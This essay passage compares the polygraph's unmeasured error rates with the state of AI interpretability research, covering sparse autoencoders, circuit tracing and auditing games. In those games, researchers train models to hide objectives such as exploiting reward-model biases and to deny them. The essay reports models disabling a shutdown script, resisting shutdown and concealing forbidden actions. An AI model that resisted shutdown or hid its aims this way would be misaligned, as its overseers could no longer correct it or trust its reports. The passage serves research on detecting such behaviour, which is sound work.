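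A bigger problem is that a field can become self-sustaining without having produced anything reliable. Quantum computing counted as self-sustaining in 1996, when physicists had only recently built the first quantum logic gate, and clean meat did in 2013, after a televised tasting of one hamburger. Interpretability probably meets this standard already, since universities and every leading AI company employ people to work on it. So the durations give at best a lower limit on the time a field needs to produce a dependable tool.

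### How long, and how often never

| Sample | What the years measure | Duration | Not there yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 promising findings | Publication to licensed use | Up to about two decades for the five that succeeded | 95% |
| 32 prominent treatments | First description to highly cited study | Median 24 years, or 17 if the treatment held up | None, because of how the group chose them |
| Ten technology fields | First deliberate work to self-sustaining field | Median 18 years for the eight that succeeded, 22.5 for all ten | 20% |

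The medians range from 17 to 24 years, and single cases took between 4 and 63 years. The share that hadn't arrived after two decades or more is much less certain, at 20% for large, well-known fields and 95% for individual findings. Interpretability is a large field, but people want it for a specific and demanding purpose, and a field can prosper for decades without achieving what its funders wanted. A 20% chance of failure therefore looks too low for its use in assurance.

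### The polygraph

The polygraph, or lie detector, is meant to find out whether someone is hiding something, which is close to one of the main hopes for interpretability. The National Academies' *Lie Detection and the Polygraph* traces it to physiological measurements that researchers developed early in the twentieth century. The machine records reactions such as heart rate, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions. In the comparison question technique, a common version of the test, the examiner looks for stronger reactions to questions about the suspected offence than to other uncomfortable questions. But an honest person who is afraid of being disbelieved may react just as strongly as a liar, which is the same difficulty that brain imagers have with reverse inference.

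American institutions adopted the polygraph widely anyway. Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002) counted at least 20 federal polygraph programmes with more than 500 examiners, and reported that 62% of police departments required job applicants to take the test, up from 19% in 1964. Sullivan's *CIA and the Polygraph* (2017) reports that in the intelligence agencies, the result was most often the deciding factor in whether an applicant got a security clearance. Courts, however, generally don't admit polygraph results, according to Federal News Network's *Why agencies still use polygraphs and what a recent failure means* (2026).

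The most thorough assessment of the polygraph is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), in which a committee of scientists judged whether the test was suitable for screening government employees. The committee estimated the test's accuracy from 57 studies, all of which concerned a specific incident, typically a mock crime like those in the fMRI studies of lying. Across 52 sets of laboratory results, the median accuracy index was 0.86. Guessing would score 0.5 on this index, as it would on the Duke researchers' accuracy score. The polygraph is therefore much better than guessing, at least in a laboratory and with people who haven't practised beating it.

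The committee thought accuracy in real use was almost certainly lower, because volunteers in a mock crime risk very little, while an employee may lose a career. Screening is even harder because there is no specific incident to ask about. Two people who once mentioned something minor to a friend may interpret "Did you ever reveal classified information?" differently, and someone who answers honestly may still feel they are lying.

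### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The test is unsuitable for screening even if its accuracy is estimated generously. The committee showed this with a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 people, ten of them spies, assuming an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than the evidence supports. The examiner can choose how strong a reaction counts as failing, so the table gives the committee's numbers for a strict and a lenient threshold, with the resulting odds in the last two rows.

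| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 1 in 201 | 1 in 21 |
| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | 1 in 4,197 | 1 in 1,245 |

With the strict threshold, investigators must look into 1,606 people to find eight spies. The lenient one leaves 41 people to investigate, but most of the spies go undetected, and passing is almost no evidence of innocence, because the chance that a given employee was a spy was only 1 in 1,000 before the test. The committee called this "an unacceptable choice" and concluded that the test was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening.

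Investigators have no follow-up test to confirm a failed polygraph, as doctors do for a positive Down syndrome blood test. The committee therefore advised that if agencies used the polygraph at all, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate in detail, which is a finding use. The committee worried more about assurance use, because officials who trusted a pass too much might relax their other precautions, and a trained spy would have the motive and resources to learn how to pass.

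### A century without a measured error rate

The National Research Council found that polygraph research "has not progressed over time in the manner of a typical scientific field". The theory behind the test was weak, and its researchers worked largely apart from the psychologists and physiologists who might have improved it. The agencies had thousands of real tests to learn from, but they did not agree on what counted as a correct result. Some judged the test by whether it caught serious violations, and others by whether it produced confessions to anything at all. They also did not collect their data in a form that could be used to estimate the error rate.

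Confessions help explain why agencies kept using the polygraph. People who believe it works may admit to things, or not apply for the job in the first place. But there is no evidence that they confess more readily to a working polygraph than to an inactive machine they believe is working. An agency can therefore benefit from the test without learning whether its verdicts are right. AI companies could end up in a similar position if they judged an interpretability tool by the number of interesting problems it found and never counted the ones it missed.

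Sixteen years after the review, Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019) concluded that the quality of research had changed little and that the committee's findings still stood. Supporters claim that the comparison question technique is at least 90% accurate, but its error rate in practice remains unknown. In 2006–07 the US Department of Energy cut its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Other agencies kept using polygraphs. Loving (2026) reports in *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* that investigators tested about 50 members of the Pentagon's Joint Staff in August 2026 to find out who had leaked information to journalists.

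Interpretability researchers can experiment on a model far more freely than a polygraph examiner can on a person. But the flaws they plant in models for auditing games resemble the mock crimes in polygraph studies, and a tool that detects planted flaws may do worse on flaws that arise on their own.

Government agencies accepted the polygraph decades ago (step 4), but nobody has completed step 3. A forecaster who counted only the years to acceptance would therefore call the polygraph a success. A forecast of when interpretability will deserve trust must require both measured error rates and acceptance, and it should include the polygraph as an unfinished case.

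## The attempt to reverse-engineer language models, and why leading teams changed course

Mechanistic interpretability was for years the best-known branch of interpretability research. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes its aim as reverse-engineering a network into algorithms that people can understand. A company with such an account of its model could look for hidden aims in the model's calculations, much as a programmer looks for a fault in source code. Researchers have found millions of features and traced some short chains of reasoning, but nobody has come close to a full account of a commercial model. By December 2026 the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both moved to nearer-term goals.

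### A neuron for cats and cars

Researchers developed the reverse-engineering approach on image models. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues published a study of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They described what individual neurons responded to and how neurons combined into circuits, which compute one concept from others. But one neuron responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars, and the researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer.

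Language models looked even harder to interpret. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls two results from 2023. Anthropic had a rater score the interpretability of neurons in a small language model out of 14, and the median neuron got 0 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

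The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts on the same neurons. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) treated superposition as the problem to solve before working out how to apply the methods to large models.

### Three concepts in two neurons

Suppose a network has two neurons and needs to store three concepts. It can give each concept its own combination of activations:

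| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Cars | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tax law | −0.5 | −0.87 |

On a graph, each row is an arrow of length 1, and the three arrows point 120 degrees apart. The next layer measures how strongly a concept is present by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching number in that concept's row and adding the results. If the input is about cats, the reading is 1 for cats and −0.5 for each of the other concepts. Many networks turn negative readings into zero, which leaves the correct readings of 1 for cats and 0 for the others.

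The scheme fails when concepts appear together. If cats and cars are both present, the activations add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and the next layer gets a value of only 0.5 for each concept. If all three concepts are present, the activations cancel out and the next layer gets no signal. But these cases can be rare. If each concept appears in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more appear together in only about 0.03%. A network with one neuron per concept would miss the third concept in the 1% of inputs where it appears, so training would tend to favour the shared arrangement.

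Larger networks can gain far more from this, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows very quickly with the number of neurons. But it also makes the network harder for researchers to understand. Neuron 1's activation changes for cats, cars and tax law, so nobody could work out what the network stores by studying that neuron alone.

### How a sparse autoencoder looks for features

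If superposition is the problem, researchers need to recover the arrows without knowing in advance what they stand for. A sparse autoencoder attempts this in two stages. It turns a list of activations, x, into a longer list of feature strengths, f, and then tries to rebuild the activations from those strengths:

f = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, and training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂. Each column of W₂ is one feature's arrow, usually with a length of 1. Training minimises

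‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. The researcher chooses λ to set the penalty's weight.

In the example, activations of 1 and 0 could mean either cats at strength 1 or cats at 1.5 with cars and tax law at 0.5 each, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. Both descriptions rebuild the activations perfectly, but the penalty is λ for cats alone and 2.5λ for the mixture, so training favours the first.

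The penalty also introduces errors. With λ at 0.2, representing cats at the correct strength of 1 gives a loss of 0.20, while representing them at 0.9 gives a loss of 0.19 (0.01 from the error and 0.18 from the penalty). The autoencoder will therefore understate the concept slightly, and it may also merge concepts. If two concepts with perpendicular arrows usually appear together at strength 1, separate features add a penalty of 2λ, but a single feature pointing between them adds only about 1.41λ. Training finds a short description of the activations, which isn't necessarily the one the network uses.

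Despite these flaws, the early results were striking. In 2023 Anthropic researchers broke a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human evaluator who did not know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. The 30 million features that Amodei mentions came a year later, from Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models.

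### From features to circuits

A list of features doesn't show how a model gets from a question to an answer. In 2025 Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing, which links features into a diagram for one prompt at a time. It works roughly as follows:

1. Researchers train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a transcoder, to imitate what the neurons in each layer compute, using features in place of neurons. Whatever it fails to reproduce goes into an error term.
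2. They run the model on a prompt and hold some parts of the calculation fixed, mainly attention, which determines how much each word draws on earlier words. With these parts fixed, the influences of features on one another simply add up.
3. They calculate each influence as the strength of the earlier feature times the weight of its link to the later one.
4. They drop the weak links, draw a diagram of the rest, and test it by changing features in the original model.

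Suppose a Dallas feature has a strength of 2 and a link of 0.6 to a Texas feature, while a feature for the word "state" has a strength of 1 and a link of 0.3. Multiplying strength by link gives contributions of 1.2 and 0.3, so Dallas accounts for 80% of the Texas feature's activity. Anthropic's researchers got much better evidence than a plausible label by replacing the Texas features with ones for California. The model then answered Sacramento instead of Austin, as their diagram implied.

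However, each diagram covers only one prompt, and it doesn't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another, because the method holds attention fixed. Anthropic's researchers reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### What the reconstructions lose

One way to test a sparse autoencoder is to replace a model's real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of short posts, Bushnaq (2024) pointed out that doing this in a single layer, with one of the best autoencoders of the time, usually left a model predicting text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Studying circuits means replacing several layers at once, which can do more damage.

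Published scores made the damage look small. Researchers often reported the share of performance that the autoencoder preserved compared with deleting the activations altogether, and Leo Gao of OpenAI agreed with Bushnaq that this gives misleadingly big numbers. Take a model with a loss of 2.0, where loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. If the loss rises to 2.3 with the autoencoder and to 10 with the activations deleted, the score is

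(10 − 2.3) / (10 − 2.0) ≈ 96%

But loss falls very slowly as companies spend more on training. One early estimate was that loss is proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.05. By that estimate, a 15% higher loss corresponds to training with about a sixteenth of the compute, since 1.15²⁰ is about 16. This conversion is rough, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied to Bushnaq that the right curve for a given model is hard to find.

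The missing part also includes things the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, but Anthropic's researchers found features for only about 60% of them. They could similarly miss an unusual aim that mattered in few situations.

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and then tried them on practical tasks. It expected a classifier built from a few interpretable features to handle unfamiliar inputs better than a probe trained on raw activations, but it mostly didn't. Attempts to remove knowledge from a model using its features were also disappointing. The autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, according to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving this work lower priority.

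The team still thought autoencoders were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of whether it has any information about a person. But it found that researchers who already know what they want to detect do better to collect examples and train a probe. This makes autoencoders more promising for discovery than for assurance.

### Google DeepMind turns to practical tasks

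In December 2025 Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues explained the team's wider change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal in favour of "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers start from a safety problem that matters for advanced AI, pick a measurable task on current models that should show progress on that problem, and try the simplest methods first. The team thinks it would have learned the limits of autoencoders much sooner this way. It had spent months improving the balance between reconstruction error and sparsity without knowing how small an error would be good enough.

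One of their examples needed no interpretability tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that it would be shut down before it finished solving maths problems in a computer terminal, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that the model was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When the prompt said that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Another group later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with such an instruction, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

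Under the new approach, a team usually expects signs of progress within two weeks, so it may miss important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Nanda and colleagues concede that this might be true, but they think the field already has plenty of researchers who prefer basic science. They answer "Maybe?" to whether they are giving up on complete reverse-engineering, but say they are not giving up on the larger goal of making advanced AI safe.

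Their view of how networks are structured helps explain the decision. They suspect that a network has some clear structure that explains the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Interpretability research has made progress on the clear structure but little on the rest. That progress may be enough to explain many problems after they appear, but it is a weak basis for concluding that a model has no problems.

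### Anthropic's team follows a year later

Anthropic's interpretability team kept the ambitious goal for longer. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that the team had previously focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the past year had moved towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now looks for misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words, and for the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic science, including work on how models generalise from their training.

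Lindsey's reasons are mostly about need. Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so their chain of thought may become less informative. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. The team had already done practical work of this kind in audits of released models.

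The two teams' decisions are better evidence about timing than about whether full understanding is possible. They suggest that people with some of the best access to models and computing power did not expect the full programme to deliver when safety work would need it. Neither team changed course because someone had proved full understanding impossible. Amodei's bet on an "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years doesn't strictly depend on that programme, because a scanner can be useful without explaining everything. But he drew much of his confidence from progress in tracing circuits, and his company has since put more of its effort elsewhere. Results that arrive 6 to 18 months after December 2026 would come between June 2027 and June 2028.

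### Could anyone understand a whole network?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the programme rests on a mistaken assumption. Writing in AI Frontiers, he compares large models to the weather and the brain, which scientists study through large-scale patterns because tracking every molecule or neuron is impractical. A model's weights can fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might fill a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If an explanation that short could capture the model's abilities, he argues, engineers could probably have built a much simpler model. A short explanation must therefore leave things out, and it will tend to omit the unusual cases in which models are most likely to be dangerous.

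A language model's size does not by itself rule out reverse-engineering it. A team can find and repair a fault in millions of lines of code by reading the relevant part, even though no programmer keeps the whole program in mind. Unusual cases are harder to account for. To be sure that a model has no hidden aim, a researcher must also know that nothing in the unread parts would overturn that conclusion. Experiments can also mislead, because when researchers switch off one component of a network, others sometimes take over its function, which makes the first one look unimportant.

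Hendrycks also points to the field's record and calls the returns "roughly nonexistent". Some methods for highlighting the parts of an image that influenced a decision gave almost the same picture after researchers set layers of the network to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different collection of text. Researchers spent months identifying components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, but their explanation became less accurate when the task's format changed slightly.

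That criticism is too harsh. Potts lists cases in which interpretability led to better models, starting with a 2013 study that used it to find a leading image classifier. These cases show that the research can help engineers, but not that it can rule out a danger. Hendrycks favours methods that read and change patterns spread over many neurons. These methods still examine a model's internal computation, so he objects to one branch of interpretability, not the whole field.

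Nanda is also sceptical. In May 2025 he argued that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing, as currently practised, would provide highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent AI, by which he meant something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He had once believed that interpretability could be that reliable, but had come to think that its tools always leave some error and that proving the absence of deception is extremely hard. He thought a breakthrough was still possible, perhaps from automated research.

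Nanda wanted to combine imperfect methods instead. Suppose one monitor checks a model's outputs and misses 20% of dangerous actions, while another checks its activations and misses 30%. If their errors are independent, together they miss 6%. If they tend to miss the same actions, they could together miss as many as 20%. Much of interpretability's value in such a combination would depend on whether it catches what other methods miss, and the hidden aims that matter most may be hard for every method to detect.

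Gao defends the ambitious programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal view published in December 2025. He thinks that understanding mechanisms makes it much easier to tell what is going on inside a model, and that it is too early to declare the programme dead. As evidence, he cites circuits that are getting simpler and more faithful to what the network does. His group trained small language models with most of their weights fixed at zero, so each neuron has few connections and researchers can follow a complete circuit for a simple task.

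This is a real advance, but researchers built these networks to be easy to interpret. Crystallographers took 45 years to get from the structure of table salt to that of a protein, and nobody yet knows how large the gap is between Gao's small models and commercial ones.

### Were the neurons readable all along?

In October 2026 Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misjudged neurons from the start. He retrained InceptionV1 on the same data and at the same size, with ordinary improvements to its design. In the last layer, 99–100% of the new version's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He found the network broadly readable across a 300-fold range of sizes. A smaller version used broader concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated concepts as superposition would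 predict.

He also reinterprets the famous examples. The neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. The circuit that introduced superposition to the field seemed to show a network storing a car feature among neurons for dogs, so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata, who found that circuit with Olah in 2019, now says that no later neuron uses that combination of neurons. He knows of no other published circuit that shows a feature being stored and recovered this way.

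For language models, he reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Counting positive and negative activations separately, he estimates that about 90% of cases have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Some jobs look unrelated only because they grew out of one another during training. For example, one neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job.

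Researchers outside Goodfire have found some support for this. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they contribute to a model's output. For example, one neuron in a Llama model responds to questions about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and about the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John". A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. The study relied on the Jacobian lens, a new way of reading activations that Ayonrinde and Lindsey were still improving in October 2026 (*Circuits Updates*).

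Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks superposition would create too much interference among the neurons. She does expect something like it in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, because space is much tighter there. Researchers often train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, so the absence of superposition in the neurons would not remove the need for those autoencoders.

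Other researchers doubt that clean neurons would change much. *Media Monitor* reports that Potts called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal computation. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right if they measure different things, because a label for each neuron doesn't explain what thousands of them compute together. Cammarata agrees that the role of combinations of neurons is still an open question.

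The number of neurons involved is very large. A companion paper by Cammarata's colleague Curt Tigges and others tested how many neurons a model needs for each token, or piece of text. In one model, keeping the most active 7.8% of neurons and setting the rest to zero limited the rise in loss to 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit to 23 models and found that larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total.

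| Model family | Weights, smallest to largest model | Neurons needed for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

At one second per neuron, a person would need about 79 hours to read the labels of the 286,000 neurons behind a single token. Even the 2.9% limit is generous, since on the early estimate of how loss depends on computing power, it is equivalent to giving up more than two-fifths of the computing power used in training. inneratom-ai also found that the model Tigges's group tested keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, when the count includes a part of the network that the group had left untouched.

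A circuit for one particular behaviour can be far smaller, since it leaves out everything that doesn't affect that behaviour. In November 2025 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, built small, faithful circuits from neurons. If Cammarata is right, finding such circuits will become easier, because researchers can work on the network directly instead of on an imperfect copy. OpenAI seems to take the idea seriously. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and its chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The possible deal gives Goodfire a commercial stake in whether Cammarata is right, so independent tests of the 90% figure are especially important. inneratom-ai has said it will run one.

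### How far the programme has come

| Step | Features and neurons | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First demonstration | 2020 (images), 2023 (features in a language model) | 2020 (images), 2025 (a commercial language model) |
| 2. Routine replication | About 2024 for the method, less clear for particular findings | Partly, for selected behaviours |
| 3. Measured error rates and shared standards | Not reached | Not reached |
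| 4. Acceptance as a full account of a model | Not reached | Not reached |

Many groups can now train a sparse autoencoder and find features that people recognise, so the table gives a date for replicating the method. That doesn't show that the field's findings replicate. If Cammarata is right about the circuit from 2019, the field's founding example of superposition was a misreading that stood for about seven years, longer than Chang's wrong protein structures. If he is wrong, leading researchers still disagree about what a few neurons in a small, old and much-studied network do.

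The largest gap is the lack of measured error rates. Reconstruction error measures how much of a model's activations an autoencoder preserves, but not how many of the autoencoder's features the model uses. Interpretability tools can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating each explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and a test against specific alternatives. It also warns that several explanations may fit the same data equally well, in which case more data of that kind would not show which is right.

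The programme is not late by the standards of earlier methods. It is six years old, counting from the 2020 study of InceptionV1, whereas 24 years passed between the first human fMRI studies and a large test of that method's error rates. Interpretability researchers could move much faster, because they can build networks with known contents and check whether their tools find those contents.

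## Tests of interpretability where the right answer is known

Measuring how often a detection method misses flaws or raises false alarms requires some models known to have a flaw and others known to lack it. Nobody can sort commercial models this way with confidence, so researchers rely on auditing games, in which they plant the flaw themselves. Interpretability tools have helped in some of these games, but AI investigators using them still miss planted flaws more often than they find them. Few games have included models without the flaw.

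### A model trained to please its graders

Companies often train a chatbot using a reward model, a second network that scores the chatbot's answers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a small Claude model to exploit the supposed biases of reward models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the training. The model first read invented documents about an Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so.

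Four teams investigated the model without knowing its motive. The three with access to its weights and training data found the motive, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and questioned the model, so the exercise did not show how much the interpretability tools contributed.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a later repeat of the game with AI agents in place of the human teams. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, these agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the flawed model, but not with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have served mainly as an elaborate way to search for incriminating documents. Such a search would help much less with a flaw that didn't come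 from any particular document.

### Fifty-six models with planted flaws

A single flawed model can't provide an error rate, however many teams examine it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 flawed models. They chose 14 flaws, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. They planted each flaw in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, with one model for each combination.

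An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any of the ten was right. With conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The success rate was highest, at 58.0%, with a tool that used a second AI system to write many varied fragments of text for the flawed model to continue. This tool needed no access to the model's activations.

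Interpretability tools helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their flaw from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models that had learned from demonstrations, the rate stayed at about 34%. Sparse autoencoders made little difference on any of the models, and a technique meant to push models towards honesty reduced overall success to 22.3%.

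Some of this reflects how the agent used the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence when tested separately and still not help the agent. The agent sometimes neglected the tool, mistook noise for a signal, or failed to turn the evidence into a guess. A stronger investigator might do better. But a company also needs to know how often its own investigators will succeed with a tool, so it is reasonable to test the tool and investigator together.

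AuditBench is a good candidate for the start of step 3 (measured error rates) in auditing. But it can measure only misses, because all 56 of its models are flawed. Anthropic included sound models in a different game, in which a human auditor and an AI agent had to pick out the three saboteurs among five models. Two sound models are too few to measure the rate of false alarms. A method that wrongly flagged 30% of sound models would clear both about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

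### Turning activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describes a model's activations in ordinary English. Like a sparse autoencoder, it learns to rebuild the activations, but from a short text instead of a list of features. It consists of two copies of the model under study:

1. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives the activations from one point in a text and writes a description of them.
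2. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only this description and tries to produce the original activations.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and adjusts the reconstructor to make fewer errors.

Without preparation, the verbaliser writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries that another Claude model had written, in which it imagined what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They measured success by the share of variation explained:

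share explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

If the reconstruction has an error of 0.3 and guessing the mean has an error of 1.0, the share is 70%. The first stage of training typically reached 30–40%, and the finished autoencoders reached 60–80%.

A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the description is true. The two copies could have developed a private code that carried information in the choice or order of words rather than in their meaning. To test for this, the researchers reworded the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning.

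The researchers also tested whether the descriptions matched something the model used. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the autoencoder's description suggested that the model was already planning to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, calculated how this changed the reconstructed activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

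### Invented details

The autoencoders' descriptions also contain invented details. One description of the couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another AI model to check such claims against the original passages. They found a substantial rate of false claims, which did not fall with further training. Claims about a passage's general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average, so this test can't reliably show whether a particular claim is true.

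These checks all concern what the text said. A claim that the model suspects a trap can't be checked this way, so the researchers changed the situation in ways that should make suspicion more or less likely. When they rewrote eleven safety and ability tests to look more like ordinary use, the autoencoders reported signs of test awareness less often, or equally often, on every test. This is good evidence that the descriptions respond to suspicion, but it doesn't show how often they are right. In one test, the autoencoders missed some cases, because the model wrote down its suspicion more often than they detected it. The researchers had sampled only 50 points from each long response.

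### An audit with and without the autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the model with the 47 habits. They trained a natural language autoencoder on general text that excluded the invented documents, and gave it to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, the agent had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited the biases of reward models. In a typical win, the agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found a description of this as a known reward-model bias in the autoencoder's output.

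Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with the autoencoders succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the model's training data. Agents without the autoencoders succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This improvement answers the objection that interpretability tools merely help investigators search the training data. But most attempts still failed, and Anthropic advises caution because the target is a toy model.

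The agents also had an advantage they would lack when searching for an unknown flaw. Earlier research had shown which layer of this model to search for the motive, and the researchers trained the autoencoder on that layer. Autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned specific habits but never the reward model behind them. Investigators who don't know what they are looking for would have to try many layers, which would take a lot of computation because an autoencoder writes hundreds of words to describe a single point in a text.

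### Words a model is inclined to say

The Jacobian lens is a cheaper tool that gives a list of words instead of sentences. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, another Anthropic paper from 2026, explains how it works. Researchers calculate how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would affect the model's last layer, both at that point in the text and at later points. They average these effects over many positions in 1,000 passages. This gives one table of numbers for each layer, called J, which they use to read any activations h from that layer:

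word scores = W × norm(J × h)

Here norm rescales the numbers, and W is the table the model uses to turn its last layer into scores for possible next words. The highest-scoring words are those the activations tend to make the model say, now or later. Averaging over many passages is essential because a single passage would mostly show what the model was about to say there.

Arithmetic is a simple test with a known answer. To work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, a model would naturally calculate 21, then 42, then 49. In Claude Opus 4.5, the lens showed these three numbers in successively later layers. Replacing the 21 with another number changed the model's answer only when the replacement was made around the layer where it had appeared, and the same was true of the 42.

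The researchers also tried the lens on the model with the hidden motive. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared for a comparison model without the motive. The contrast is strong, but the researchers knew which two words to count. An investigator who didn't know would have seen them in a list with "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and would have had to guess that they mattered.

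Other researchers soon reproduced some of the main results. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, an outside assessment that Anthropic had requested, describes a lens that the reviewer and two students built for a Chinese model, Qwen 3.6 27B, from just 25 passages. The reviewer considers the lens clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses but less useful for confirming them, and expects it to give false positives. A reader who replied to the review had tested a lens on a smaller Qwen model that sometimes followed hints without admitting it. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this, against 0.690 for a method that only counted words, a smaller advantage than the reader had required in advance. On examples with nothing hidden, the lens scored 0.591, which the reader counted as chance.

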